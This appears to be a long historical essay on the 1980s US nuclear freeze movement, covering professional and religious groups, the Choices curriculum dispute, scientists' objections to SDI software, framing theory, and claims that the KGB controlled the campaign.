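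Lawyers know how to draft an agreement so that both parties understand what it forbids, and how to settle disputes about whether someone has broken it. The freeze needed this work because it had no authoritative text. The argument that nuclear weapons were illegal was more ambitious but harder to use, because no court could make a superpower obey. Lawyers also had no special knowledge of whether the Soviets would sign.

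### Educators for Social Responsibility

Roberta Snow, a teacher and administrator in Brookline, Massachusetts, had watched doctors and lawyers organize and thought teachers had a greater responsibility than either. *Teacher Starts Educators' Group To Oppose Nuclear Arms* (DeAbreu, 1982) reported in January 1982 that she had founded Educators for Social Responsibility (ESR). She and an associate were answering up to 50 inquiries a day, and chapters were forming in California, New York City and elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times (1985) dates ESR's launch to Memorial Day weekend 1982, when Tony Wagner, later its head, wrote a funding proposal. Most likely, Snow started the group and Wagner turned it into a funded national organization.

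Members of Educators for Social Responsibility claimed to know how to discuss a frightening subject with young people. Snow had developed a high-school course on weapons technology and the political, economic and ethical questions it raised. In March 1982 the group held a meeting for 220 teachers in Cambridge. It later took visiting Soviet educators into dozens of American classrooms.

Snow also wanted to win over larger organizations. ESR, which was small and new, lobbied school boards and asked teachers' unions to adopt statements on nuclear disarmament. The largest of these organizations was the National Education Association (NEA), with about 1.7 million members. Its Vermont affiliate organized a student forum on arms control in April 1983 and won the union's peace trophy for it, according to Education Week (1983).

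### The dispute over *Choices*

Classroom lessons on nuclear war were more controversial than lectures by doctors because students, unlike the adults at a PSR symposium, could not get up and leave.

The best-known lessons came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which began at MIT in 1968 after two graduate students called for a research strike, according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*. The group worked with the NEA and its Massachusetts affiliate on *Choices* (1983), a set of ten lessons for junior high schools. The lessons covered the arms race, the effects of nuclear weapons and ways to resolve conflicts, including personal ones.

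*The Scandal of Peace Education*, a hostile but detailed review in the conservative magazine Commentary, describes an edition with 1987 budget figures. Students looked at a picture of a mushroom cloud, heard accounts of Hiroshima and discussed their feelings in small groups. They drew circles on a map of their city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do, much as PSR's speakers did for adults. In other exercises, they shared out candy and bid for a dollar bill to learn why cooperation might work better than competition.

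Two of the review's criticisms are hard to answer:

- **The budget exercise.** Students divided 20 tokens among public needs and then saw the government's supposed division, in which defense got nine tokens, or 45 percent. The reviewer put the real share at 26 to 29 percent, which would be between five and six tokens.
- **The hundredth monkey.** In this fable, monkeys on a Japanese island learn one by one to wash sweet potatoes. When the hundredth learns, the habit spreads from mind to mind through almost the whole tribe. The lesson presented this as a scientific finding and told students they might be the hundredth monkey in preventing nuclear war. Researchers had only seen monkeys copying one another.

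The reviewer also complained that a fact sheet on the Soviet Union described the country's war losses and unfriendly neighbors but left out the Gulag and Soviet invasions of other countries. That was a serious omission from lessons meant to help students understand the conflict. He was less convincing when he predicted that students would feel disgust for America and compared them with the children who accused their neighbors of witchcraft in Salem, because he offered no evidence from students who had taken the unit.

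Both sides also argued about children's fear of nuclear war. John Mack, the Harvard psychiatrist who introduced *Choices*, wrote that young children were already telling adults they were afraid of dying in one. Wagner cited a study in which half of American high-school students were deeply concerned about the threat. *Commentary* replied that most research on the subject was amateurish and political, and that children easily pick up fear from adults. None of this shows whether the lessons made children more or less afraid. Testing that would have required questioning students before and after the unit and comparing them with students who hadn't taken it.

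The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the NEA's rival, criticized the lessons in its 1983 resolution *Teaching, Curriculum and Propaganda*. The AFT accepted that all classroom materials are biased, but it objected to a national union using lessons to promote its own political positions, and to materials that encouraged children to write to their representatives or collect signatures for ballot questions. The AFT had an interest in embarrassing a competitor, but it promised to follow the same rule. Organizers who ask professional societies to take a position may get one they don't want.

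President Reagan accused the NEA of trying to "brainwash" students, and *Choices* was one of the two guides he had in mind, according to Time's *How to Anger the President*. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly estimated in *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism* that teachers were using *Choices* in about 2,000 classrooms. The Union of Concerned Scientists said 2,000 schools were taking part in its educational programs in November 1983, according to Education Week's *Educators Issue ‘Parent Advisory’ On Post-Nuclear-War TV* (1983). Neither figure measures how many students finished the unit.

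In Education Week (1983), a defender of such courses suggested that teachers point out the bias in their materials and invite a speaker with a different view. This was good advice, and would have addressed many of the complaints about *Choices* where teachers followed it.

Opponents failed to keep the subject out of schools. *Commentary* complained that the NEA and ESR had persuaded Oregon and several large cities, including New York and Los Angeles, to require teaching on peace or nuclear war. But the courses could do little directly for the freeze. A thirteen-year-old who studied *Choices* in 1983 could not vote until 1988, after the freeze campaign had merged with SANE. Meanwhile, the NEA had to defend itself against the president and a rival union.

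### Software that nobody could test

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) names as a co-founder Severo Ornstein, who had worked on a computerized air-defense system early in his career. The members copied the chapter structure of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) and its practice of speaking only as experts. As a registered nonprofit from 1983, CPSR concentrated on education and did not lobby for particular laws.

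Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) had 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members at its peak in 1988–89, after the freeze campaign had ended. By then its main subject was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan announced just as the group was getting organized.

CPSR's members argued that nobody could trust the software for a national missile defense. The system would have to detect launches, track thousands of objects, choose targets and check for hits within minutes, so the program would be enormous. Large programs contain errors, many of which appear only in real use. But nobody could stage a full Soviet attack as a test. A simulation would include only the attacks its designers had imagined, and the Soviets would have every reason to try something else. The software's first real test would therefore be a nuclear war, which would leave no time to fix errors.

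A shield for cities needs to be nearly perfect. In 1987 the Soviet Union had about 9,800 missile warheads, so a defense that stopped 99 percent of them would still let about 98 through. Deterrence requires less reliability, which answers the objection that both countries already relied on missiles they had never fired in a nuclear war. A country can deter an attack even if many of its missiles fail, as long as the enemy expects enough of them to work.

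CPSR's argument was therefore very strong against Reagan's promise to protect the population and weaker against a limited defense. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the program's director, testified that an early system would mainly disrupt the timing and structure of a Soviet attack. Software with errors might still do that.

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, gave the argument more weight. He had served on an advisory panel for the program and did not share all of CPSR's objections to military computing. When he resigned in 1985, he wrote that the program's goals could not be achieved and that the money had dazzled his colleagues. CPSR circulated his reports.

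Members disagreed about whether to rely so heavily on technical arguments. Lucy Suchman, one of the founders, asked whether they should also say that some weapons were wrong. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the limits of computers. His approach could persuade people who had no moral objection to nuclear weapons, but it would stop working if engineers overcame those limits.

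CPSR also opposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon program that funded artificial intelligence for uses such as driverless vehicles and naval battle management. In a 1984 article, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman warned that AI systems might behave inappropriately in unanticipated situations, and argued against letting them make decisions that could have devastating consequences. Many computer scientists, including some at Xerox, supported the program anyway. The program promised to pay for research in a field that already depended on military money.

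Most CPSR members had secure jobs, and managers at Xerox neither supported their activism nor threatened them over it. Engineers at military contractors had more to lose, including their security clearances. Another group, Boston's High Technology Professionals for Peace, helped people find work outside the defense industry.

### Refusing missile-defense money

University scientists acted more directly by pledging to refuse research money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By May 1986 almost 7,000 had signed, all in fields the program needed. They included 15 Nobel laureates and a majority of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments. The next month nearly 1,700 scientists and engineers at government and private laboratories asked Congress to cut the program back to exploratory research.

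The pledge comes close to the last of the four levels of support, because signers promised to do something themselves. But a professor who would never have applied for the money gave up nothing by signing, so the number of signatures does not show how much research the program lost.

The pledge did not stop the program. The Pentagon could hire contractors instead of reluctant professors, and the program had awarded $10.9 billion in research contracts by mid-1987. Companies and laboratories in California had received about 45 percent of the money.

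The pledge probably had more effect as evidence of what experts thought. In a March 1986 poll, physicists opposed the program two to one. The Union of Concerned Scientists paid for that poll, but a Cornell survey that October found even stronger doubts among National Academy of Sciences members in the relevant fields. Ninety-eight percent of them thought the program could not effectively defend the population if the Soviets took countermeasures.

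The American Physical Society, the country's largest professional society for physicists, commissioned a study of laser and particle-beam defenses. The Defense Department gave the 17-member panel classified briefings, and after 18 months the panel published a 424-page report in April 1987. It concluded that scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such defenses were possible. Some crucial technologies had to improve by a factor of more than a million.

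A Pentagon spokesman replied that his department was optimistic and the physicists were pessimistic, but offered no substantive criticism of the report. It was hard to accuse the panel of ignorance because it had access to secret information, and the society hadn't asked its members to oppose the program. Senator John Kerry, who did oppose it, could then quote the report as independent evidence.

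### WAND and Peace Links

Women who spoke about weapons often had trouble being heard. Donald Regan, Reagan's chief of staff, publicly doubted that women could understand throw-weight, the load a missile can carry. Representative Patricia Schroeder had served on the House Armed Services Committee for years, yet television producers repeatedly canceled her appearances when they found a man to replace her.

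Caldicott founded Women's Action for Nuclear Disarmament (WAND), originally the Women's Party for Survival, in 1980 after meeting hundreds of women on a speaking tour who wanted to get involved. Betty Bumpers, the wife of Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas, founded Peace Links in 1982. Both were still growing in 1987:

| | WAND | Peace Links |
|---|---|---|
| Size in 1987 | 22,000 members | 28,000 women in its network |
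| Appeal | Women should question experts and take political power | Women should join a patriotic effort to prevent nuclear war |
| Where women met | House parties and training for speakers | Mostly existing community groups |
| Elections | Gave over $100,000 to 47 candidates in 1986 | Nonpartisan |

Peace Links aimed at women in "middle America" who might have avoided a protest group. Every October it held a Peace Day, which it called a patriotic celebration, but it was still attacked in the Senate over supposed Soviet ties. Its director, Nina Solarz, thought women had left nuclear issues to men for too long, but she doubted that her members saw the subjugation of women as part of the arms race.

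Peace Links therefore recruited whole groups at once (bloc recruitment), while WAND mostly recruited women one at a time. A community club with Republican and Democratic members could invite a Peace Links speaker without dividing them, but would have found it harder to work with WAND, which paid for election campaigns. But WAND could reward or punish members of Congress. Politicians had some reason to listen, since Reagan's support in 1984 was six to eight points lower among women than among men.

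By 1987 six national women's peace groups were competing for money, and some critics thought they duplicated one another's work, but Solarz wanted more groups. Her view makes sense if each group reaches women the others can't, as WAND and Peace Links probably did.

### Ground Zero Week

Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the National Security Council under three presidents, founded Ground Zero in late 1980. It was an educational organization that took no position on the freeze or any other proposal. He planned a week of lectures and discussions, modeled on Earth Day, for April 18–25, 1982. According to Time, the group had 400 volunteers in 140 cities. It mailed local coordinators instructions for placing a marker in their town and describing what a one-megaton bomb would do there.

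The NEA, the United Auto Workers and the National Council of Churches were among the sponsors. More than 250 colleges and universities, in all 50 states, had joined by late March, according to organizers quoted in Education Week (1982).

The National Council of Churches already supported a freeze, so it didn't need a neutral event to get involved. The colleges are better evidence that neutrality helped. A state university could hardly endorse a policy that its legislature, donors and professors disagreed about, but it routinely held lectures and could provide a hall, speakers and an audience without voting on anything. Of the four levels, colleges could skip endorsement and go straight to lending resources or running their own programs.

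But Molander could not tell people what to do after the lectures. He hoped they would feel compelled to work with the government on a solution, "whether it be disarmament, a freeze or some other option." The freeze campaign had a specific answer. Some observers think Ground Zero Week helped draw the crowd that filled Central Park seven weeks later, and it may have, but the freeze was already national news by then.

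## Why churches and professions found nuclear arms easy to adopt

Colleges could join Ground Zero Week without saying what governments should do. Many churches and some professional bodies went further and called for a halt to new weapons or for mutual disarmament, although few of their members knew much about missiles. One possible explanation is mission fit, or how far an issue falls under duties, doctrines or expertise that an organization already claims.

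Organizations seem to take up an issue readily when they can treat it as part of their existing work and it doesn't divide or hurt their members. Churches and doctors already had doctrines and duties that covered mass killing. Nobody disputed what a nuclear weapon does to a city, because people had seen it at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The freeze was a simple request that applied equally to both superpowers, and supporting it required little sacrifice from most members. Earlier work had also left trained people and useful texts.

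If this is right, an organization for which one of these statements was false should have been harder to win over. Interest should also have been higher in years when the statements were true.

### Framing theory

Framing is how activists present a problem to win support. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide it into three tasks: saying what is wrong and who is to blame (diagnosis), proposing a solution (prognosis), and giving people a reason to act (motivation).

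Robert Benford studied the disarmament movement of the 1980s, including groups in Austin, Texas, and found that activists argued bitterly over what caused the nuclear threat. Some blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, or an outdated system of rival states. Others blamed the United States, the Soviet Union, or both. A group's view of the cause usually limits the solutions it will consider. The freeze was unusual because it fit nearly all of these views, so people who blamed the Pentagon could sign the same petition as people who blamed the Kremlin.

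Benford and Snow use "resonance" for how well a frame works on its audience. It depends partly on credibility, meaning that the activists are consistent, can point to evidence, and have speakers people trust. Peace groups recruited former insiders such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, for this reason. Resonance also depends on whether the message touches the audience's central values, everyday experience and familiar stories. These ideas cover some parts of the mission-fit argument better than others:

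| Part of the argument | Matching idea in framing theory |
|---|---|
| Existing doctrine or duty | Central values and familiar stories |
| Agreed harm | Evidence people can point to |
| Simple, mutual request | Prognosis |
| Low cost to members | None |
| Trained people and texts | Trusted speakers, but not staff or money |

The theory can easily become circular. If the only evidence that the freeze resonated is that it spread, resonance can't explain why it spread. Benford and Snow admit that researchers who study contests between rival frames often conclude little more than that the winners had the more resonant frame. Benford (1997) had already complained that researchers were neglecting systematic empirical work.

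A later and more systematic study, Ketelaars's *What strikes the responsive chord* (2016), used surveys of more than 5,000 people at 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain. It found that frames did better when they related to everyday life and had a specific target. Everyone surveyed had already come to a protest, so the results are weaker evidence about how to recruit people who hadn't. The finding about everyday life also makes the freeze's appeal harder to explain, because most Americans never saw a missile. PSR handled this problem well by giving talks about a bomb hitting the audience's own city.

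### Existing doctrine and duty

Bishops could address nuclear arms through just war doctrine, and doctors through their duty to prevent what they could not treat. Churches and professions could also use their usual methods. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, observes that clergy brought sermons and pastoral letters to the nuclear debate, while educators brought courses and conferences. Bishops already knew how to write letters about war, and their churches expected them to.

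But a relevant doctrine does not determine which policy an organization supports. The West German bishops shared the American bishops' moral tradition but backed NATO's option of using nuclear weapons first. Many evangelicals had much the same scriptures as the churches that called for disarmament, but leaders such as Zimmerman put evangelism ahead of contested political questions.

Doctors are a useful test because their duty stayed the same while their behavior changed. They already accepted preventive medicine as a duty in 1962, when the New England Journal's editorial board objected to PSR's papers, but few thought it covered war until PSR's members persuaded them. Advocates inside the profession therefore had to create part of the fit between nuclear arms and its mission. In 1961, an outsider would probably have judged nuclear arms a poor fit for the AMA's mission.

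An organization could endorse the freeze even if the issue had no connection to its mission. Towns had no doctrine about nuclear weapons, but most Vermont towns that considered the freeze at their 1982 town meetings approved it. They rarely did anything more, whereas the Presbyterians and the Catholic bishops, who could connect the issue to their own teaching, planned years of work on it. This suggests that a connection to the organization's mission matters more for sustained work than for a vote, although towns also lacked a church's staff and weekly gatherings.

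### A harm people had already seen

Supporters and opponents of the freeze largely agreed about what a nuclear explosion would do. They disagreed about how likely a war was, whether the country could recover from one, and whether new missiles would prevent one. An organization could describe the harm with confidence without settling these harder questions first.

Agreement about the harm was not enough to produce a movement. Hiroshima was just as well known between 1963 and 1980, yet Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons in those years, as the historian Paul Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy*. Interest also faded after the Cold War. FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) reports that nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among public concerns, while describing the danger as growing.

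Vivid descriptions of the harm could discourage people. Benford identified four kinds of reasons that activists gave one another for taking part: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and people had a duty to act. The more activists stressed severity and urgency, the less they themselves believed that action could work, and they relied more on duty to keep going. *Scared stiff*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 1986, argued that "bombing run" talks had numbed many people and recommended appeals to anger, love and hope.

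Churches and medical groups may have suited the issue partly because they already relied on a sense of duty that doesn't depend on a promise of success. A doctor keeps treating patients who may die, and a priest keeps preaching even though people keep sinning.

People can also organize around a harm that nobody has yet seen. Computer scientists and physicists campaigned against Reagan's missile defense program before its software existed. With no wartime failure to point to, they had to rely on expert predictions that most people couldn't check. A visible precedent such as Hiroshima therefore seems helpful but not necessary, as long as people trust the experts.

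### The same demand on both countries

An essay in Waging Nonviolence describes a protester who was jailed for demonstrating at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and thought the United States should dismantle its weapons whatever Moscow did. Thirty years later, he had changed his mind about the freeze. He concluded that it had won over many ordinary Americans because it was mutual. They distrusted the Soviets, and neither country had to keep to the freeze if the other broke it.

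He cites polls from 1982 and 1983 in which more than 70 percent of the public supported the freeze. Those results show that a mutual freeze was popular, but not how much of its popularity depended on it being mutual. A pollster could have tested this by asking half the sample about a mutual freeze and the other half about a freeze by the United States alone.

Other evidence suggests that making the freeze bilateral mattered a good deal. The main peace groups had favored an American moratorium before Forsberg proposed a bilateral one, and had won much less support. The Catholic bishops and the Presbyterians both had members who would have rejected unilateral disarmament. In 1983 some activists wanted the campaign to oppose each new weapon until a freeze was in place. Kehler told Roach and Tullos that opposing individual weapons, even bilaterally, would distract from the comprehensive freeze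 and lose its popular appeal.

The mutual demand also caused problems inside the movement. Benford found that activists in Austin argued about how to present their cause as well as about what was true, and that these disputes both harmed and helped their groups. One reader of the Waging Nonviolence essay complained that the freeze had taught Americans to accept arms control instead of disarmament. A movement limited to people who shared his view would have been more consistent, but few parishes would have joined it.

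The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) raises a different objection, that disarmament activism presses democracies much harder than dictatorships. This was true of the freeze in practice, because American churches and town meetings could put pressure only on Washington, even though the freeze's terms were equal. The objection weakens the case that the campaign would have produced an equal agreement. But the equal wording could still have attracted organizations, since most of them were judging the text they had been asked to support.

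Peace groups later gave up the bilateral language. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, a study based on surveys of these groups in 1988 and 1992, found a shift toward broader, more radical ideas as the movement shrank. Radical groups may have driven away moderates, or the moderates may have left first. The end of the Cold War had also made a US-Soviet freeze seem out of date.

A simple request did not always bring in the most people. In a study of West German campaigns, Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht suggested that framing a campaign around more problems can attract more kinds of groups, provided people see a plausible connection between the problems. The alliance with public housing tenants in Memphis fits this well. The national proposal was simple enough for local groups to add their own concerns.

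### What members stood to lose

Southern Exposure published a SANE estimate that a freeze in 1983 might put more than 300,000 jobs at risk. About 100 million Americans were employed, so that was roughly three jobs in every thousand. Most congregations and medical societies had few members whose pay depended on new nuclear weapons.

But the jobs were concentrated in certain towns. In Oak Ridge, Tennessee, activists wanted the Y-12 weapons plant to convert to other work, but they had not convinced its workers or the community that other jobs would be available. Few freeze groups had planned for this problem. Draper's employees in Cambridge had similar reasons to fight the weapons ordinance.

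The freeze endorsements from 25 national unions are weak evidence against this, because a national union can pass a resolution when only a small share of its members build weapons, and the resolution doesn't close anyone's plant. A better test would be how local branches at missile factories voted, and whether those branches did anything afterward.

The South offers a larger test, because military bases and contractors were important to much of its economy. Roach and Tullos counted the freeze votes of House members from the eleven states of the old Confederacy. Subtracting these from the national totals gives the votes from everywhere else:

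| House vote | Old Confederacy | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| August 1982 | 22 of 107 (21%) | 180 of 328 (55%) |
| May 1983 | 46 of 116 (40%) | 232 of 319 (73%) |

Southern members were much less likely to support the freeze in both years. Their support still nearly doubled, helped by an election and by amendments that weakened the resolution. When the House approved money for the MX missile that same month, 98 of the 116 voted for it.

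Military spending seems to explain part of the regional difference. Arkansas and West Virginia received few Pentagon contracts, and their members of Congress supported the freeze more than those from the Deep South. Both chambers of West Virginia's legislature endorsed it. But Arkansas's two Democrats and two Republicans in the House often split by party, which the state's low military spending doesn't explain. North Carolina had the country's fifth-largest military payroll, yet activists there collected more than 40,000 signatures, won a vote in the lower house of the legislature, and lost in the state senate by 25 to 24.

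Southern churches and voters were easier to win over than southern politicians. Several Tennessee freeze groups grew out of Christian organizations, and a majority in Miami-Dade approved the freeze. In Austin, 14,000 of the 17,000 people who voted in an unofficial "people's election" supported it, though those who took part were likely to be supporters already. A Methodist could sign a petition at very little risk, whereas a member of Congress who opposed the Pentagon might lose a base or a contract for his district.

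Low cost therefore seems close to necessary for broad support. It also helps explain why the support was often shallow.

### People and texts from earlier work

When the freeze became popular, the Presbyterians already had their report and Physicians for Social Responsibility had its 1962 papers. In New England, the American Friends Service Committee had paid organizers, and some local volunteers had experience from the fight over the Seabrook nuclear plant.

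New books helped beginners catch up. A report obtained under the Freedom of Information Act for the Nautilus Institute's *Freeze* (2012) reviewed the books that informed the debate, including one by Senators Kennedy and Hatfield and one by the writer Jonathan Schell. Although the report was also concerned with the books' effect on the administration, the reviewer concluded that they gave readers enough information to take part intelligently in the argument over nuclear policy.

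Experienced people and existing texts made growth faster and mistakes less likely, but a new organization could get them from others. Educators for Social Responsibility and the computer professionals' group were both new, but could follow PSR's example.

### Nuclear power and Central America

Comparing issues within the same organizations or communities helps show which conditions mattered. In 1980, Massachusetts voters approved a moratorium on nuclear weapons but narrowly rejected one on nuclear power plants, even though they had the same churches and doctors for both questions. Unlike weapons, the plants supplied electricity and jobs, experts disagreed about their dangers, and a moratorium on them required no equal sacrifice from a foreign country.

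The same difference supports Halsted's view that PSR should keep to nuclear war. A doctor who thought reactors were safe could still agree with everything said about burn victims in Detroit. PSR would probably have lost some of these doctors if it had widened its subject, and Benford and Snow report that such extensions often cause disputes about purity and turf.

Central America was a harder issue still, because the United States was backing governments and rebels in the region's civil wars, and opponents were asking Washington to change its policy without making a matching demand of Moscow. Americans also disagreed about who was responsible for the killing. Southern Exposure reports that peace workers in Nashville and Memphis feared the freeze would draw attention away from research on American intervention there, apparently because the freeze was more popular.

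Yet some congregations in the sanctuary movement took far greater risks than most ever took for the freeze, sheltering Central American refugees in defiance of immigration officials. Benford and Snow list sanctuary among the movements whose message matched the culture of their audience, and the Bible contains many commands to protect strangers. Congregations could also meet the refugees and help them directly. A strong religious duty could therefore persuade a committed minority to take serious risks, but low risk and a demand on both superpowers were probably better at winning a majority.

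### Why the early 1980s?

Churches already had just war doctrine in 1975, and everyone knew about Hiroshima, so neither can explain why the Freeze movement suddenly grew in the 1980s. Meyer argues that changes in politics and policy explain more of the rise and fall of antinuclear protest than activists' tactics and claims do.

In *A Winter of Discontent*, his history of the freeze, Meyer argues that experts usually leave the public out of nuclear policy because each faction expects the government to listen to it. When a faction loses that access, it turns to the public for help. He says this happened after SALT II failed and Reagan appointed officials who distrusted arms control. One chapter is called "The Defection of the Elite," but Meyer also examines what organizers did and doesn't claim that dissatisfied experts created the movement by themselves.

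The divisions among experts and the issue's fit with the missions of churches and professions complement each other as explanations. Former officials, such as Molander and some of the bishops' witnesses, gave churches and schools the expert support they lacked, but the officials needed organizations that would listen.

*The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* puts more weight on Reagan, particularly his arms buildup, his hostility to Moscow and his officials' loose talk about limited nuclear war. These factors explain the movement's rapid growth better than its beginnings, which came before his election. The fear they caused also affected people who belonged to no organization, so it can't explain why so much of the response came through churches and professional groups.

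News coverage seems to have both helped and hurt the campaign. It spread the results of the Vermont votes and gave the Catholic bishops a much larger audience than their parishes did. But Entman and Rojecki (1993), in *Freezing out the public*, argue that the news media helped keep the public quiet while the government pursued a policy that most people opposed. Coverage could have both effects, because people may learn from it that a movement exists without being encouraged to think it can succeed.

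The European marches of autumn 1981 may well have contributed to the rapid growth in early 1982 by showing Americans that huge numbers of people in allied countries were also worried. But they came too late to explain the first ballot victories or PSR's early revival.

Money from foundations and rich donors is also unlikely to have started the movement, since the national campaign's first budget was so small. But it may have influenced the message. According to Southern Exposure, one objection to linking the freeze with human needs, as activists did in Memphis, was that it might endanger funding. Benford and Snow describe Steve Valocchi's finding that the civil rights movement's emphasis on rights won out partly because of who controlled important sources of money. The freeze's moderate wording may have similarly helped it with donors as well as bishops.

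### Necessary and helpful conditions

One campaign can't show exactly which conditions an organization needs, because many things changed together between 1980 and 1983. The comparisons with the South, nuclear power and Central America narrow the possibilities, but each differs from the freeze in several ways. Daniel Cress and David Snow used a better design, comparing 15 more and less successful organizations of homeless people in eight cities. They found that, among the combinations of factors that led to success, a clear account of the problem or its solution appeared most consistently. A similar study of the freeze would need to include the churches, towns and medical societies that declined to take part.

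On the existing evidence, the conditions look like this:

1. **Low cost to most members.** Probably necessary for broad endorsement, though a committed minority may accept high costs.
2. **A request that people with different politics can accept.** Probably necessary for broad support. The freeze met this condition by being simple and mutual.
3. **Broad agreement about the harm.** Probably necessary, but a past example such as Hiroshima is only helpful.
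4. **An existing doctrine, duty or expertise.** Unnecessary for a vote, but probably necessary for a lasting program. Advocates may have to persuade members that it applies.
5. **Trained people and texts.** Helpful, and new groups can borrow them.
6. **A political change that makes the issue urgent.** Probably necessary for rapid growth, and mostly outside organizers' control.

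## The charge that Moscow controlled the freeze

Because the freeze would bind the United States and the Soviet Union equally, it appealed to people who distrusted Moscow. In 1982 its opponents began telling those people that the KGB, the Soviet security service, was behind it. If the opponents were right, the churches and towns that had called for a freeze were unknowingly working for a foreign government.

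People on both sides of the dispute often treated three claims as one: that Moscow favored a freeze, that Soviet agencies tried to influence American peace groups, and that those agencies created or controlled the freeze campaign. There is good evidence for the first two claims but very little for the third.

### What Moscow wanted

In February 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed freezing medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. This would have kept the new Soviet missiles in place and prevented NATO from deploying its own in response. In May 1982 he offered to freeze the number of long-range weapons as soon as new talks began, and the next month he told the United Nations that a mutual freeze was "close to the Soviet point of view."

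A US government service that monitored foreign media reviewed these statements that November. Its memorandum, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), concludes that Soviet leaders encouraged the movement but "carefully stopped short of endorsing any of the specific proposals" of the Americans. The movement's strength in the spring of 1982 seemed to surprise Soviet commentators. But the analysts used only published and broadcast material, so they could not have detected a secret operation.

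Reagan thought Moscow liked the freeze because the Soviets were ahead. That was a reason to examine the terms carefully, but it was not evidence of who wrote them, since Moscow would have had to like any arms agreement it signed.

### John Barron's article

The charge first circulated in small conservative publications. In February 1982 John Rees, who wrote for the far-right John Birch Society, claimed that the Soviet Union was running the worldwide disarmament campaign. By April the weekly Human Events was reporting that a KGB officer was involved in the American freeze.

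Reader's Digest took the charge to a much larger audience in its October issue. In *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, Barron (1982) wrote that the KGB had led "millions upon millions" of honorable people to make common cause with the Soviet Union. He relied partly on Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who had defected in 1979. Levchenko had worked on "active measures," the Soviet term for efforts to influence foreign opinion through propaganda, forgeries and front organizations.

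Barron was most convincing about the World Peace Council, an international body based in Helsinki. It had condemned Western weapons but never Soviet ones, had endorsed the invasion of Afghanistan, and had no visible source of money. The FBI also considered it a Soviet front.

His evidence about the American campaign was much thinner. He wrote that the KGB "helped organize and inaugurate" it, citing the presence of two Soviet officials at its founding conference in March 1981. He said one of them, the embassy counselor Yuri Kapralov, was a KGB officer, and told the Washington Post that three intelligence or security services, which he would not name, had confirmed this. He also pointed out that the conference met less than a month after Brezhnev's speech.

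Forsberg replied to each of the article's allegations in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. On the timing, she noted that her Call had appeared in April 1980 and that organizers had started planning the conference that September. She could have added that about 95,000 people in western Massachusetts had voted for a moratorium three months before Brezhnev spoke. His speech therefore did not set off the campaign.

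Forsberg said the campaign had openly invited the two officials to explain how Moscow might respond to a freeze. They were unenthusiastic and urged the United States to ratify SALT II instead. That advice does not fit the charge that Moscow launched the campaign, since Forsberg, its founder, thought SALT II was too weak.

The article also named Terry Provance of the American Friends Service Committee, who had attended the first meeting of the US Peace Council, the World Peace Council's American affiliate. Forsberg said Provance stayed for two hours to make sure his organization was not involved. This is only the campaign's account, but even a longer visit would have shown contact without proving Soviet control.

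Her reply doesn't show that Kapralov was an ordinary diplomat. The FBI told Congress that an unnamed Soviet diplomat assigned to active measures at the Washington embassy had spoken to many American peace groups. An open invitation gave such a diplomat an audience, whatever the organizers intended.

Barron's sources also came under attack. The Village Voice's *The Spy Who Came Down on the Freeze* (1983) printed passages from his article beside very similar ones from a report Rees had written seven months earlier. Rees had been a police informant, and in a 1968 memo the FBI had called him "unscrupulous" and his information unreliable. Barron said the report was one of more than 200 sources, and Rees called the similarities a coincidence. Barron probably did borrow from Rees, but Rees could still have quoted speeches correctly. The matching passages also describe a US Peace Council meeting,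 not the freeze campaign.

### What the CIA, the FBI and Congress said

In October 1982 Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired the freeze. William Clark, his national security adviser, asked the CIA to comment on Barron's article. CIA director Casey replied on October 6 in *John Barron's Article in Reader's Digest* (Casey, 1982). He called the article "generally accurate but somewhat exaggerated" and deferred to the FBI on its details about KGB activity in the United States.

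Reagan went further at a press conference on November 11. He said that most freeze supporters were sincere but that foreign agents "were sent to help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going." The next day his spokesman, Larry Speakes, gave reporters a list of evidence that included State Department reports and two Reader's Digest articles. NBC News checked the government reports and found they did not discuss the American freeze movement.

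Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told NBC that no intelligence agency had ever offered "the least suggestion" that Soviet influence was behind the freeze. Human Events' *The KGB and the Nuclear Freeze* (1982) complained, fairly, that NBC had not told viewers Moynihan was a sponsor of the freeze resolution.

The House Intelligence Committee had already heard secret testimony on active measures in July, and it released most of it late in the year. The official statements compare as follows:

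| Official | Soviet attempts to influence peace groups | Creation or control of the American freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Edward O'Malley, FBI, July 1982 | KGB officers asked contacts to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and distribute leaflets | Communists helped plan the June 12 rally, but he did not credit them with its large turnout |
| William Casey, CIA, October 1982 | Moscow was manipulating and financing some groups in Western Europe | The freeze would probably have had impressive momentum anyway, which Barron tended to overlook |
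| Edward Boland, House committee, late 1982 | Not covered in his summary | No evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated it |
| William Webster, FBI, April 1983 | Not covered in his remark | The Soviets did not seem to have dominated or successfully manipulated the overall effort |

Boland was not a neutral judge, because his district included some of the Massachusetts towns that had voted on the moratorium in 1980. But Casey and Webster worked for the administration making the charge, and neither supported the claim that Moscow had created the movement.

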